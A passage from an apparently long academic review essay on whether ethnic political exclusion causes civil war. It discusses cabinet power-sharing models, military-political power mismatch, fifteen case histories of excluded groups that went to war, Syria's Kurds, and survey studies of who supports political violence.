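In a review of the book, Bleck (2020) explains that exclusion made the government more vulnerable in two ways: it angered people in Darfur, and the government lost the brokers who had told it what was happening there and persuaded others to stay out of a rebellion. The second effect does not depend on grievance. It is close to Fearon and Laitin's view that a government can defeat a small rebel band if it knows who and where the rebels are. Exclusion then matters partly because it deprives the government of that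 knowledge, which it could not recover by building schools or apologising for past insults.

This may help explain why Laitin, a leading sceptic of grievance-based explanations, endorsed Roessler's book. In his comment for the publisher, he still attributes the initiative to "violence entrepreneurs" who mobilise the excluded minority, rather than to the minority as a whole.

Roessler also tested the argument on 35 African countries, then interviewed politicians from the factions involved in the Second Congo War. The war began in 1998, after Laurent Kabila broke with the Rwandan and Congolese Tutsi allies who had brought him to power a year earlier. Roessler chose it as a typical case of the statistical pattern, so it helps show how allies become enemies but provides little evidence of how often they do. It is also an imperfect example of a rebellion by an excluded group, because Rwanda's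 army took part.

### How African rulers fill their cabinets

Many African rulers have brought other ethnic groups into government despite the danger these partners pose. Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2013), in *How Is Power Shared In Africa?*, identified the ethnicity of more than 90% of the roughly 4,000 ministers who served in fifteen African countries between independence and 2004.

A group with ten percentage points more of the population had, on average, 7.7 points more of the cabinet posts. The leader's own group received a further 11 points. In a typical cabinet of 25, those 11 points amount to the leader's post plus 1.75 others, which is similar to the advantage of the party that forms a coalition government in a parliamentary democracy. Group size mattered about as much for the top posts, such as defence, finance and justice. When the leader changed, the gains and losses were mostly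 confined to the old and new leaders' groups. After the death of Guinea's president Sékou Touré in 1984, for example, his group, the Malinke, lost posts and the new leader's group, the Susu, gained them.

Francois and colleagues explain this with a model in which a leader uses posts to prevent both revolutions and coups. To prevent a revolution, he has to keep the excluded part of the population small enough that fighting is not worth its while:

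largest safe excluded share = δε(1 − r) / [r(1 − δ)]

Here r is the fraction of the value of government posts that survives a revolution, ε is the yearly chance that the leader falls for an unrelated reason, such as illness, and δ is the value people put on income next year relative to income now. With r = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.95, the leader can safely exclude 21% of the population. If a revolution destroyed half as much (r = 0.95), he could exclude only 10%. Excluded people are more willing to wait when a revolution would destroy more of the value of the posts they hope to gain, and when the leader is more likely to fall anyway.

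To prevent a coup, the leader must give each insider a large enough reward, x:

x ≥ γ(x̄ + F)

The insider's coup succeeds with probability γ. If it does, he gets x̄, the share of the posts he could keep as leader after rewarding his own supporters, plus F, the private benefits of leadership. If one coup in four succeeds, he needs at least a quarter of that total to stay loyal. Where coups are easy and the government has little to hand out, the leader may not have enough to win the supporters he needs to prevent a revolution and also keep all of them loyal. If he doesn't, the model has no peaceful solution, and he faces Roessler's trade-off.

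These cabinets seem hard to reconcile with EPR, where excluded groups make up about two thirds of the group-years in which a group could have rebelled. Some of the gap comes from counting groups instead of people. In the model, leaders always include the largest groups and leave out the smallest, so a government can exclude most of a country's groups but few of its people. The choice of countries also matters, because the fifteen do not include Sudan, Chad, Rwanda, Burundi, Ethiopia or Angola, all of which have had major ethnic wars. Francois and colleagues cite Roessler's count of only five rebellions in the fifteen countries from 1960 to 2004, which seems low for a list that includes Liberia, Nigeria, Uganda and both Congos.

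A cabinet post can also carry little power. *Power Mismatch and Civil Conflict* (Morelli, Ogliari and Hong 2023) compares EPR's codings with cabinet lists for fourteen African countries from 1992 to 2012.

| Status in EPR | Average share of cabinet posts held by one group |
|---|---|
| Dominant | 53% |
| Senior partner | 26% |
| Junior partner | 14% |
| Powerless | 9% |
| Discriminated | 7% |

A 9% share of a 25-member cabinet is about two ministers, though Morelli and colleagues call the shares of the powerless and discriminated groups negligible. EPR's experts may have considered these ministers tokens. Some ministers may also be assigned to the wrong group, since Morelli and colleagues inferred some ministers' ethnicity from their birthplace when they found no direct evidence.

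Experts, too, can believe that a government excludes a group that in fact holds cabinet posts. The political scientist Donald Horowitz wrote that Ghana's president Kwame Nkrumah appointed no Ewe to his cabinet after 1961, but Francois and colleagues found Ewe ministers in charge of finance, health, labour and communications between 1962 and 1965.

The cabinet data make it implausible that African rulers routinely keep every rival group out of office. They are much weaker evidence that members of those groups had a real share of power, or that their ministers shared the benefits with them. In a 2012 working-paper version, Francois and colleagues explore how posts could be divided fairly among elites while ordinary members of some groups still do badly.

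### When power sharing enforces itself

A ruler who promises to share power may break the promise once the danger has passed. In *Power sharing with weak institutions*, Robert Powell (2024) models this problem and argues that a powerful elite struggles to commit to such a promise when institutions are weak. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) add that a deal does not really share power unless it would leave the ruler worse off for breaking it. Where no court can punish the ruler for breaking the deal, a rival needs some force of his own, which he could also use in a coup.

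Roessler and Ohls (2018) argue in *Self-Enforcing Power Sharing in Weak States* that power sharing can still last if each side is strong enough to retake the capital after losing its place in government. Excluding a strong rival is dangerous, so the ruler reluctantly shares power and accepts the risk of a coup. The rival, in turn, is deterred from seizing the whole government because the ruler's group is strong enough that it would soon fight him for the capital.

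If either side is weak, power sharing tends to fail. A ruler can exclude a weak rival with little risk. A weak ruler faces a greater danger from a strong rival, who could use a share of power to seize all of it without fearing much retaliation. The ruler may therefore exclude the rival even though a serious rebellion is likely.

A group's location and size therefore affect whether it gets into government. A large group near the capital can threaten the ruler there, but a small one on a distant border usually cannot, however badly the government treats it. According to Bleck, African countries in the data where both sides were strong had more power sharing and fewer rebellions, but more coups. Benin had repeated coups in its first years of independence and has not had a civil war.

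Paine (2019), in *Ethnic Violence in Africa*, traces some of these differences to precolonial states. He argues that groups that had their own state often had advantages that brought them into government after independence, where their members were well placed to stage coups. Leaders who feared losing power also had reason to exclude the other groups in the country, which made rebellion by those groups more likely.

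Paine's argument complicates the evidence from colonial history that inclusion prevents war. That evidence compares groups as if one group's place in government did not affect another group's risk of fighting. If a group with a precolonial state used its place to exclude its neighbours, its inclusion could have contributed to their rebellions even if it stayed peaceful itself. Counting only that group's own wars would then make inclusion look better for the country than it was.

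### The gap between military and political power

Nearly 80% of Africa's major ethnic groups have never taken part in a civil war, according to a University of Rochester account of Paine's research. Many of these groups have spent years out of power. Morelli and colleagues try to explain why some groups fight and others don't by looking at power mismatch, their term for the gap between a group's military strength and its share of political power.

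Suppose a group has a share p of political power and a probability m of winning a war against the government. If S is the value of everything the two sides are dividing, the group has pS in peace and can expect mS from war, less the cost of fighting, c. It gains by rebelling if:

c < (m − p)S

A group with 10% of the power and a 40% chance of winning can expect to gain 30% of S from a war, before costs. If the war costs it 20% of S, it has reason to fight. A group with no power and a 10% chance of winning can expect to gain only 10% of S, so at the same cost it has no reason to fight. The second group is treated worse, but in the model it stays at peace.

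Military strength is hard to measure for a group that has never fought. Morelli and colleagues therefore trained a machine-learning model on 657 yearly records of conflicts in Africa and Asia, each with at least 25 deaths. They counted the side that lost fewer people, relative to its population, as the winner. This rule matched the outcome 77% of the time in wars where another dataset recorded one. The model predicts the winner from 198 characteristics, including location, population, land, foreign support and past wars, and they used it to estimate m for every group.

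The model was right in about 70% of cases, compared with 64% for always predicting the more common result. According to the article, however, governments won about 79.5% of the training cases. If that is correct, always predicting a government victory would have been more accurate than the model. Population alone did no better than guessing, so the new measure improves on the usual one but is still a rough guide to who would win a war.

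The main test covers 44 countries in Africa and the Middle East from 1992 to 2012. Morelli and colleagues called a group mismatched if it was in the top quarter for military strength and the bottom half for political power, or in the bottom quarter for strength and the top half for power. Groups were in conflict with the government in 11% of group-years. This figure is high because the study counts every year of a conflict and includes clashes with a single death. Mismatched groups were about five percentage points more likely to be fighting than other groups in the same country and year. Morelli and colleagues describe this result as a correlation. They put the relative increase at about 30% in one passage and 50% in another.

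Cabinet data from fourteen countries made it possible to measure the gap between a group's military strength and its political power. Small gaps had no detectable effect on the probability of conflict. Among groups with larger gaps, a one-standard-deviation increase roughly doubled that probability when the group's military strength exceeded its political power. This fits the model, in which a group fights only if the gap exceeds the cost of war.

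Another result fits less well. When Morelli and colleagues compared different groups in the same country, militarily weak groups with a lot of political power also fought more often than groups whose power matched their strength. When they compared each group with itself over time, that difference disappeared, but strong groups with little power still fought more often. A group's estimated military strength changes very little over time, so the second comparison probably depends mainly on changes in political status. It comes close to showing that strong groups are more likely to fight after losing power, which supports a narrower version of the claim about exclusion.

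Their best evidence for the qualification comes from 30 cases in which a group lost political status. Ten of the groups fought the government that year or within the next five years. The other twenty had held similar positions and fallen about as far, typically from junior partner to powerless, but they were generally weaker. Their median estimated chance of winning was 24%, compared with 55% for the groups that fought.

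Thirty cases is a small sample. The strength estimates also rely partly on past wars and foreign support, so some groups may count as strong because they were already inclined to fight. Losing status also seems to matter by itself. A third of the downgraded groups fought within about six years, compared with 18% of all groups in a typical five-year period. The main regressions do not help separate the two influences, because they include the mismatch but not strength and exclusion as separate terms.

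If exclusion itself caused war, a cabinet seat should make any excluded group less likely to rebel. If the mismatch between a group's military strength and its share of political power matters, the seat helps most when the group is strong, and a group that already has some power may still fight if it could win much more. Disarmament can then reduce the risk of war as much as cabinet posts do. Morelli and colleagues cite the 1998 Good Friday Agreement in Northern Ireland, which combined a share of political power and public jobs with disarmament.

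They concede that this approach to peace can conflict with fairness, since it gives groups power in proportion to the damage they could do, and a weak group would get little or none. The absence of a rebellion would also be weak evidence that such a group was safe, because the study leaves out attacks on civilians. If a government massacred an excluded group that couldn't fight back, the data would record no conflict.

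## Case histories: what happened between exclusion and war

In yearly data, a group that rebels after years of protest and repression can look the same as one that lost power in a war and kept fighting, as the Lari and Bakongo of Congo-Brazzaville did. Statistical corrections can adjust the estimated average effect of exclusion, but they cannot show what happened in a particular country.

Researchers have to read the history of each war to learn the order of events. Many have done this for a single country, but a scholar who studies one war may choose one that fits the theory. *Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?* (*Perspectives on Politics*, November 2025) avoids this problem by setting rules for which wars are relevant and applying the same questions to all of them. The political scientists Gary Goertz and Stephan Haggard call this method large-N qualitative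 analysis.

### Fifteen excluded groups that went to war

The study selected the excluded groups in EPR that a rebel organisation represented in a major war starting between 1991 and 2021. The war had to cause at least 25 battle deaths in a year and at least 1,000 deaths overall. The study left out groups that had fought before 1991, such as the Moros of the Philippines, because the old war might explain the new one. Chechnya counts once, although major wars began there in both 1994 and 1999. These rules left 15 groups, almost four fifths of the excluded groups in major wars since 1990.

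For each group, the researchers searched academic histories, news reports and human rights reports for two things that should be present if grievances over exclusion led to the war. Before the fighting, members of the group should have made collective demands on the state that explicitly mentioned their exclusion, for example in protests, petitions or manifestos. The government should then have failed to meet those demands consistently. Since the theory treats each link from exclusion to war as necessary, a case missing either one would count against it.

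| What happened | Groups |
|---|---|
| The group made demands, and the government refused them and used indiscriminate repression | Albanians in Kosovo, Indigenous peoples in Nepal, Armenians in Azerbaijan, Fur in Sudan, Banyamulenge Tutsi in Zaire, Murle in South Sudan |
| The group made demands, and the government wavered between concessions and force | Chechens in Russia, Abkhazians in Georgia, Serbs in Bosnia |
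| Armed conflict came before the exclusion | Pashtuns, Tajiks and Uzbeks in Afghanistan, Sunni Arabs in Iraq, Hutu in Rwanda, Lari and Bakongo in Congo-Brazzaville |

Nine of the 15 cases therefore fit the theory, but the test was fairly easy to pass. A demand for autonomy or independence counts as a complaint about exclusion, so almost any separatist movement qualifies, and the demand could come from only one faction of the group. A government that responded with a mixture of concessions and force counts as having failed to meet the demands. The researchers concede that they could rarely use an offer of concessions as evidence against the theory, because it is hard to know whether an offer was sincere. The study is more informative about whether exclusion or fighting came first, because that separated the nine cases that fit from the six that do not.

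### Repression that recruited for the rebels

The study traces the war in Kosovo back to 1981, eight years before the province lost its self-rule. Albanians held mass protests in Pristina, the provincial capital, and the government's immediate response killed at least 57 people. Over the next eight years the authorities arrested or questioned more than half a million people, about half the adult Albanian population. The journalist Tim Judah, whom the study cites, writes that many founders of the Kosovo Liberation Army had gone to prison in or after 1981, and that this did much to radicalise them.

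These founders were a small minority, and most Albanians kept to Rugova's boycotts for years after 1989. The political scientists Germann and Sambanis found that groups that lost autonomy often responded with nonviolent claims to self-determination, according to a summary in the security magazine Inkstick. Such claims were much more likely to end in war when the groups making them were shut out of national politics. Kosovo's Albanians had both lost their autonomy and been excluded from national politics.

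Nepal's war followed a police campaign much more closely. In November 1995 the government launched Operation Romeo against left-wing radicals in districts where many of the country's Indigenous peoples lived. The police arrested people at random, and tortured, raped and killed villagers. Maoist rebels began their war a few months later, and the campaign had given them recruits who might otherwise have stayed out of it. Indigenous people supplied many of the fighters, but the Maoist leaders came from Nepal's dominant Hindu groups and led the war partly in the name of class.

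The study argues that governments resort to this kind of violence when they cannot identify the actual dissidents. Nepal's police were poorly equipped and untrained in fighting insurgents, and the government had little information about the districts where the Maoists were strongest, because those districts largely ran their own affairs. Sudan and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo) left much of the violence to militias with their own reasons to hate the victims. In the months before the Banyamulenge rebelled, armed men from rival groups killed and robbed them at random, with the support of local officials. According to several of the study's sources, though, the government of neighbouring Rwanda organised the rebellion.

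In seven of the nine cases that fit the theory, the state's security forces were relatively weak. Serbia is a questionable example of this weakness, because its police had enough reach to question half the adults in a province. They may have questioned so many because they did not know whom to look for.

Much of this is compatible with Fearon and Laitin's account of insurgency in weak states. It leaves open whether exclusion matters, or whether any population would react the same way to random arrests and killings. Exclusion might matter by making such treatment more likely. Rørbæk (2016) argues in *Ethnic exclusion and civil resistance campaigns* that governments that exclude more of their people are more likely to meet political demands with violence, which makes peaceful resistance riskier and less likely to succeed. Rørbæk's dissertation reports that exclusion increases state violence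 and that this violence makes armed resistance more likely. If that is right, exclusion can lead to war through the behaviour of the police, even if the excluded are no angrier beforehand than anyone else.

### Governments that wavered

Russia's government at first supported the Chechen separatist leader, Dzhokhar Dudayev, as an ally against the old Soviet officials. When Dudayev declared full independence in November 1991, Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, proclaimed martial law and flew in paratroopers. Mikhail Gorbachev, who was still president of the Soviet Union, ordered the army to stay neutral, and the paratroopers surrendered without a fight. Chechnya then governed itself until Russia invaded in late 1994.

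Georgia and Bosnia also made concessions that did not last. Georgia's leaders rejected Abkhazia's declaration of independence in 1990 but agreed to give the Abkhazians, who were less than a fifth of the region's people, a majority of seats in the regional parliament. The deal collapsed as Georgian politicians fought among themselves, and Georgian troops invaded Abkhazia in August 1992. In Bosnia, Alija Izetbegović, who chaired the presidency, agreed early in 1992 to give the country's ethnic communities autonomous territories but soon withdrew his agreement.

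According to *Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?*, such concessions make it easier for a group to organise, and the force used alongside them convinces its members that only fighting will get them what they want. A government that did only one or the other might have avoided war. This is plausible, but the three governments shared more than indecision. Communist rule had just collapsed in all three countries, and their leaders were too divided or too poorly armed to carry out any policy consistently. The study mentions similar wavering before earlier wars in Myanmar and Iraqi Kurdistan, but those wars were not among the 15 cases.

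Describing all three wars as rebellions by excluded groups is also misleading. In Chechnya and Abkhazia, major fighting began when the government sent in its army. The Chechen leaders wanted to leave Russia, so a ministry in Moscow would probably not have satisfied them. In Bosnia, Serbs provoked the government's police in the hope that the Yugoslav army would intervene on their side, so the government's response was partly the result of their leaders' plans.

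### When the war came first

Afghanistan accounts for three of the six cases that contradict the theory. In 1992 rebel groups overthrew the government of Mohammad Najibullah, and Tajik and Uzbek warlords took control of Kabul, the capital. The Pashtuns, the country's largest group, lost their share of power. Two years later the Taliban, a mostly Pashtun movement, emerged in the southern province of Kandahar. According to the study, the Taliban were reacting mainly to the disorder and moral breakdown of the civil war rather than to the lack of Pashtuns in government.

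In 1996 the Taliban captured Kabul and removed the government from power. Its Tajik and Uzbek forces retreated north and continued to fight the same war, but the data list both groups as excluded and as entering a new war that year.

EPR records a group's status before war breaks out, but exclusion that resulted from a war can still appear to be its cause, because the data can treat the next round of a continuing war as a new outbreak. In Congo-Brazzaville, most of the men who fought for the Lari and Bakongo in 1998 had belonged to a militia that supported the previous government. The Hutu army that lost Rwanda in 1994 crossed into Zaire with its officers and heavy weapons and began armed raids into Rwanda within months.

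Six cases out of 15 is a high share, especially because the study left out groups with earlier wars, where this problem should be most common. But the three Afghan cases all come from one long war. If that war is counted once, four wars out of 13 contradict the theory, or 31% instead of 40%. When the researchers repeated the main statistical analysis from *Inequality, Grievances, and Civil War* without the doubtful cases, the link between exclusion and civil war became somewhat weaker but remained statistically significant.

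Iraq is harder to classify. Sunni Arabs had dominated the state under Saddam Hussein, whom the American-led invasion overthrew in spring 2003. By mid-2003, Sunni insurgents were fighting the occupation around Falluja. The study dates the first signs of Sunni exclusion to late 2004, when the main Sunni Arab party left the cabinet over the government's crackdown on Falluja and called for a boycott of the coming election. On this timeline, the insurgency led to the exclusion. The study describes resistance to the foreign occupation as another key motive for the fighting.

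The date when Sunni Arabs in Iraq became excluded from power is debatable. In May 2003 the occupation authorities dissolved the Iraqi army and barred senior members of Saddam's Baath Party from public jobs. Many Sunni officers and officials lost their positions before the insurgency was fully under way. But Sunni Arabs still had some representation at the top, with seats on the governing council that the occupiers appointed that summer.

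Many Sunnis also expected the Shia majority to dominate the new state, and the study finds that this fear contributed to the insurgency. EPR records the power a group has, not the power its members expect to lose. The researchers defend this limit by arguing that any group fighting to keep its position could claim to fear exclusion, so a theory that counted such fears would fit every war and could not explain why any particular one began. That is a good reason to separate actual from feared exclusion in the data. But a group that has ministers can still contain people who are ready to fight because they expect those ministers to be removed soon.

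### Excluded groups that stayed at peace

In all nine cases that fit the theory, the government answered the group's demands with indiscriminate repression or inconsistent policies. Because the sample includes only wars, we cannot conclude from it that these responses caused the escalation, since other governments may have responded just as badly without a war. We also cannot use it to estimate how often excluded groups stay at peace.

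Lindemann and Wimmer (2018), in *Repression and refuge*, included peaceful groups. They chose 58 ethnic groups that seemed likely to rebel because each was excluded from central power, lived in a poor country, made up a substantial part of the population and was concentrated in one area. Fewer than half of them, 25, fought, though this is a much larger share than among excluded groups in general, as one would expect from how they were chosen.

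They then coded each group for five further factors and used qualitative comparative analysis to find combinations of conditions that distinguished groups that went to war from those that did not. Groups went to war where the state had responded to early protests with indiscriminate violence and opponents had a refuge, at home or abroad, in which to organise. This is better evidence that the state's response matters, because it includes groups that did not fight. On this account, opportunity is also essential, since a persecuted group with nowhere to hide would be unlikely to start a war.

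Cederman, Schubiger and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in worldwide data on the ethnicity of civilian victims. When state forces targeted a group's civilians, the group was more likely to become involved in a civil war. But governments may target civilians because they expect a rebellion, so some of this violence could be a result of approaching war rather than a cause of it.

*Repression Works (Just Not in Moderation)*, which uses data from Chechnya and 71 countries, finds that low and moderate repression increases opposition activity but extreme repression reduces it. Beyond some level of violence, which varies from place to place, rebels can no longer find recruits, even if the government is killing more innocent people. A lack of rebellion may therefore mean that the government has crushed the group.

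### Why Syria's Kurds did not rebel

Many excluded groups did not take up arms. Lindemann (2011), in *Ethnic exclusion and the puzzle of diverging conflict trajectories*, mentions the Luo in Kenya, the Ewe in Togo, Hindus in Bangladesh and the Roma in Slovakia, among others. The Madhesi of Nepal also stayed out of rebellion while the Maoists recruited among the country's Indigenous peoples. Lindemann looked closely at the Kurds of Syria from 1970 to 2005 and compared them with the Kurds of Turkey, where the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) began a war in 1984 that has killed close to 40,000 people by some counts.

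Syria's Kurds, about a tenth of the population, had many grievances. From the late 1950s the army purged its Kurdish officers. In 1962 a special census stripped as many as 120,000 Kurds of their citizenship, and their children were born without it. The government banned Kurdish parties, restricted the Kurdish language and took land from Kurdish farmers. In 1975 it settled 4,000 Arab families on some of that land. Kurds who assimilated could reach high office, and one was prime minister in the 1970s, but few Kurds saw such men as their representatives. Turkey treated its Kurds in much the same way.

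Lindemann's main explanation is that the Syrian state could find its opponents, while Turkey often could not in the 1970s. After Hafez al-Assad took power in 1970, he brought the army, the ruling party and the civil service under common control. Tens of thousands of informers reported to the security agencies, and party members watched even small villages. Agents infiltrated the Kurdish parties and turned their members against each other. In 1973, twelve Kurdish leaders sent the president a memorandum about Kurds without citizenship, and the police arrested them. Ordinary Kurds mostly escaped violence, but they knew what the government could do, because its forces had killed thousands of people in 1982 while crushing an Islamist uprising in the city of Hama.

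Turkey had ten short-lived governments between 1973 and 1980, and its army kept to the cities and main roads of the Kurdish region. Kurdish parties were illegal, but they could organise. After a coup in 1980 the army made about 81,000 arrests in the region within two years and tortured many of the prisoners. Much of this violence was against villagers who had no part in politics. The crackdown broke most Kurdish organisations but won sympathy for the PKK, whose leader, Abdullah Öcalan, had fled to Syria in 1979.

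Lindemann's explanation also depends on Syria's willingness to shelter him. Assad supported Kurdish rebels against Turkey and Iraq on the condition that they left his own government alone. Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, describes how the PKK drew Syria's Kurds into its war with Turkey instead of mobilising them against Damascus. By the mid-1990s, Syrian Kurds made up over a quarter of the PKK's fighters. The Syrian government required tribal leaders to supply recruits. Syria's Kurds therefore count as peaceful only because researchers who study civil war look at whether a group fights its own government.

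Kurdish politics in Syria was also badly divided. By the late 1980s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), about a million Kurds had at least ten parties with almost identical programmes. Lindemann attributes these divisions mainly to repression and the lack of outside support. The historian Tejel, in *Toward a Generational Rupture within the Kurdish Movement in Syria?*, likewise emphasises that Kurdish movements depend both on politics in their own country and on conditions across the border.

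Comparing the two groups cannot establish which of these causes mattered most, because nearly all of them favoured peace in Syria and war in Turkey. Later changes in Syria provide better evidence. Syria expelled the PKK in 1998, and the Kurds of Iraq gained power after the 2003 invasion, so Syria's Kurds were no longer under pressure from abroad to keep quiet. In 2004 they rioted after security forces killed Kurds at a football match in Qamishli. The crackdown killed at least 36 people, and the police detained more than 2,000. No armed rebellion followed, which suggests that Assad's son Bashar, by then president, could still contain the Kurds without the PKK's help.

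After 2011 the Syrian state lost much of the country to non-Kurdish rebels, and the Kurds acquired a large armed force. They had the means to fight a weakened government that had excluded them for decades. Yet Al-Monitor (2016), a news site on the Middle East, reported that Kurdish forces had not directly confronted the government's army since the uprising began, and that the government had not shelled Kurdish areas as it had other Syrian cities.

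## Individuals: who supports violence, who joins and who protests instead

EPR gives all the Kurds of Turkey the same status in any one year. Some of them joined the PKK, others marched or voted for Kurdish parties, and many did none of these. Comparing groups cannot show whether the people who fight are the ones who feel wronged. Assuming that they are is an ecological fallacy, which means inferring facts about individuals from patterns among groups. Excluded groups could rebel more often even if most of their fighters were young men who needed the pay. To learn whether fighters feel wronged, researchers have to ask people what they think or trace who joined.

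### Who says that violence is justified

Armed groups depend on local people to shelter them, feed them or at least not report them. *Explaining Support for Political Violence* (Dyrstad and Hillesund 2020) therefore examines what ordinary people think of violence against the state, using a 2016 survey in Guatemala, Nepal and Northern Ireland, all electoral democracies with a history of armed conflict. Interviewers asked whether people would be justified in defending themselves with violence if the government favoured some groups, if it repressed people, if economic inequality grew, or if the military had too much power.

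*Why Do Individuals Support Political Violence?*, Peace Science Digest's summary of the study, reports that 37% of respondents in Northern Ireland, 63% in Nepal and 70% in Guatemala justified violence in at least one of these situations. About half of all respondents justified it against repression and about a third against growing inequality. These shares are far too high to identify future rebels. Fearon and Laitin's objection that grievances are too common to explain war also applies to opinions about violence.

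People with more complaints about poverty, public services or the political system were more likely to justify violence. Dyrstad and Hillesund expected this link to be weaker among people with high political efficacy, meaning those who believe that taking part in politics can make a difference. They measured it by asking whether politicians care about people's opinions or only about their votes. In a regression, an expectation of this kind takes the form of an interaction:

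support = b₀ + b₁(grievance) + b₂(efficacy) + b₃(grievance × efficacy)

One more unit of grievance changes support for violence by b₁ + b₃(efficacy), where efficacy is the belief that politicians listen. If b₃ is negative, grievance matters less to people who hold that belief. The pattern was clear in Northern Ireland and weaker in Nepal, where mass protest had worked before and may have seemed easier than violence. In Guatemala almost everyone was dissatisfied, so dissatisfaction varied too little to test the pattern. Dyrstad and Hillesund claim only "some evidence" for the interaction.

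Their questions about unemployment and corruption also capture discontent among people whose own group governs. Hillesund's earlier study of Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza, *A dangerous discrepancy* (2015), comes closer to measuring political exclusion. Palestinians who rated their civil and political rights more highly were less likely to prefer violent to nonviolent resistance. Support for violence was higher where the economic gap with the nearest Israeli district was wider, but not where the gap in education was wider.

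A voice in politics may not make people less violent everywhere. Julkif (2022), in *Self and political efficacy and the justifiability of political violence*, found that, among 41,178 respondents in 31 countries, those with less political efficacy were less supportive of terrorism. This result may differ from Dyrstad and Hillesund's because they asked about self-defence, whereas terrorism usually means attacks on civilians. People who have given up on politics may also doubt that force can change anything.

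### Being poor and feeling wronged

Psychologists have found that people often know they are worse off than others and accept it, but studies of inequality between groups usually assume that members of a disadvantaged group resent their position.

*Group-Based Injustice, but Not Group-Based Economic Inequality, Predicts Political Violence* (Sakstrup and Bartusevičius, 2024) separates the belief that one's group is poorer from the sense that the government treats it unfairly. It uses two rounds of the Afrobarometer survey, which interviewed over 37,000 people face to face in 18 African countries between 2002 and 2006. Respondents named the group they belonged to, then said whether its economic conditions were better or worse than those of other groups and how often the government treated it unfairly.

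People who thought the government treated their group unfairly were more likely than others in the same country to support political violence, to say they would use it given the chance, and to report having used it in the past year. People who merely thought their group was poorer were no more likely to support violence or be willing to use it, and were less likely to report having used it. Sakstrup and Bartusevičius suggest that members of a poor group may doubt that they could win.

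Only the question about unfairness mentioned the government, so part of the difference in results may come from blame rather than injustice. People who have fought the police may also have come to see the government as unfair afterwards. This second problem is smaller for the result on people who had never used violence but said they would, though that result reflects stated intentions rather than actions.

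Measured inequality can still predict war. Østby (2008), in *Polarization, Horizontal Inequalities and Violent Civil Conflict*, used household surveys in 36 developing countries to calculate social and economic differences between groups. From 1986 to 2004, conflict was more likely to break out where social differences between groups were larger, while inequality between individuals had no significant effect. Large differences between groups might lead more people to see the government as unjust. They might also make a disadvantaged group more cohesive, and so easier to organise, without making each member angrier.

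The same gap between people's position and how they feel about it could affect studies that use EPR, since some members of an excluded group do not mind its exclusion. These people would make the effect of grievance look smaller than it is, as would the splinter groups that EPR counts as included. Sakstrup and Bartusevičius studied economic position rather than access to government, so it is unclear how much smaller the effect would look.

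### Kurdish officials and Kurdish recruits

Interview answers are a weak guide to who will join a rebellion. Tezcür and Gurses (2017), in *Ethnic Exclusion And Mobilization*, studied actual recruitment in Turkey. They collected biographies of 2,952 governors, ministers and judges and compared how well Kurdish localities were represented in these posts. Localities with more representation gave less support to the Kurdish movement and supplied fewer recruits to the insurgency.

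Tezcür and Gurses argue that members of a disadvantaged group are unlikely to mobilise along ethnic lines while they see a way to rise within the political system. This differs from the usual case for power sharing, because a Kurdish judge who owes his career to the Turkish state does not represent the Kurds as a group, and EPR would still code the Kurds as excluded. If the argument is right, a government can reduce recruitment by giving members of a group careers, even while it denies the group a share of power.

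But governments may appoint people from districts they already consider loyal, and those districts would have produced few rebels anyway. Families in some places may also have assimilated generations ago, making their children both more likely to become judges and less likely to join the PKK. A well-placed official can help the state in other ways, such as by bringing money to his home district or warning the police about strangers there. And because the comparison is between localities, it does not show that the people who joined were the ones who saw no career open to them.

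### Demonstrating or fighting

People with a grievance can strike, march or boycott rather than fight. Research on civil war usually leaves these responses out, so it can show that exclusion makes fighting more likely but not why people fight instead of protesting.

Hillesund (2022) argued in *To fight or demonstrate?* that political and economic disadvantages push people towards different tactics. Political exclusion gives ambitious members of a group a reason to lead a movement, which makes organised protest easier. Poverty makes protest less effective, because a strike does the government little harm if the economy barely depends on the strikers. Hillesund tested this on 29,727 Afrobarometer respondents. Members of economically disadvantaged groups took part in more political violence short of civil war. If their group was also politically excluded, they avoided demonstrations. Political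 exclusion alone seemed to increase participation in demonstrations, but the evidence was inconclusive.

This seems to contradict Sakstrup and Bartusevičius, who found less violence among people who thought their group was poor. One reason may be that their test held the sense of injustice constant. If poverty leads to violence by making people feel unjustly treated, holding that feeling constant removes this effect and leaves only any ways in which poverty discourages violence.

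Hillesund (2023), in *Choosing tactics*, found a similar division among ethnic groups worldwide. Political disadvantage raised the risk of nonviolent conflict among economically advantaged groups and the risk of violence among poor ones. The pattern was strongest under authoritarian governments and where no policies remedied the group's disadvantages. Kosovo's Albanians only partly fit this pattern, because they were poor but used only boycotts for years.

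Hillesund and Østby (2022), in *Horizontal inequalities, political violence, and nonviolent conflict mobilization*, reviewed 22 recent articles on violence and 20 on nonviolent conflict. They judged the link between group inequality and violence to be robust, but found inconsistent results for nonviolent conflict.

*Escalating Ethnic Conflict* (Rørbæk 2016), the dissertation behind *Ethnic exclusion and civil resistance campaigns*, provides one of the clearest findings against Hillesund's view that exclusion encourages both violent and nonviolent conflict. Rørbæk compared 161 countries from 1950 to 2006. Most nonviolent campaigns began in countries with inclusive governments, while most violent ones began where more than 20% of the population was excluded. When Rørbæk adjusted for other factors, violent campaigns became more likely as the excluded share grew, and nonviolent ones seemed to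 become less likely.

To test his argument that repression turns peaceful resistance into armed resistance, Rørbæk divided the effect of exclusion on violent campaigns into two parts:

total effect = effect through repression + remaining effect

Repression accounted for almost half of the total effect. The remaining effect was not statistically significant, but it was more than half of the total, so its lack of significance does not show that repression is the only route. The split also assumes that no unmeasured factor, such as a government's expectation of revolt, affects both repression and rebellion.

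Rørbæk and Hillesund may disagree partly because Rørbæk studied large, organised campaigns, whereas Hillesund's pattern was strongest when the data included smaller conflicts. An excluded group may start many protests that never grow into a national campaign because the police break them up.

### Whether nonviolent campaigns work for excluded groups

Members of powerful groups start most nonviolent campaigns. Ches Thurber, writing for Political Violence at a Glance, reports that groups at EPR's three highest levels of power initiated 65% of the nonviolent campaigns between 1945 and 2006, and excluded groups only 25%. In the original EPR counts, groups at those three levels account for about 21% of group-years, and excluded groups for about 61%. Per group-year, powerful groups therefore started roughly seven times as many campaigns as excluded groups. Many of these campaigns had little to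 do with ethnicity. Serbs, for example, brought down Milošević in 2000 with mass protests against a government of their own group.

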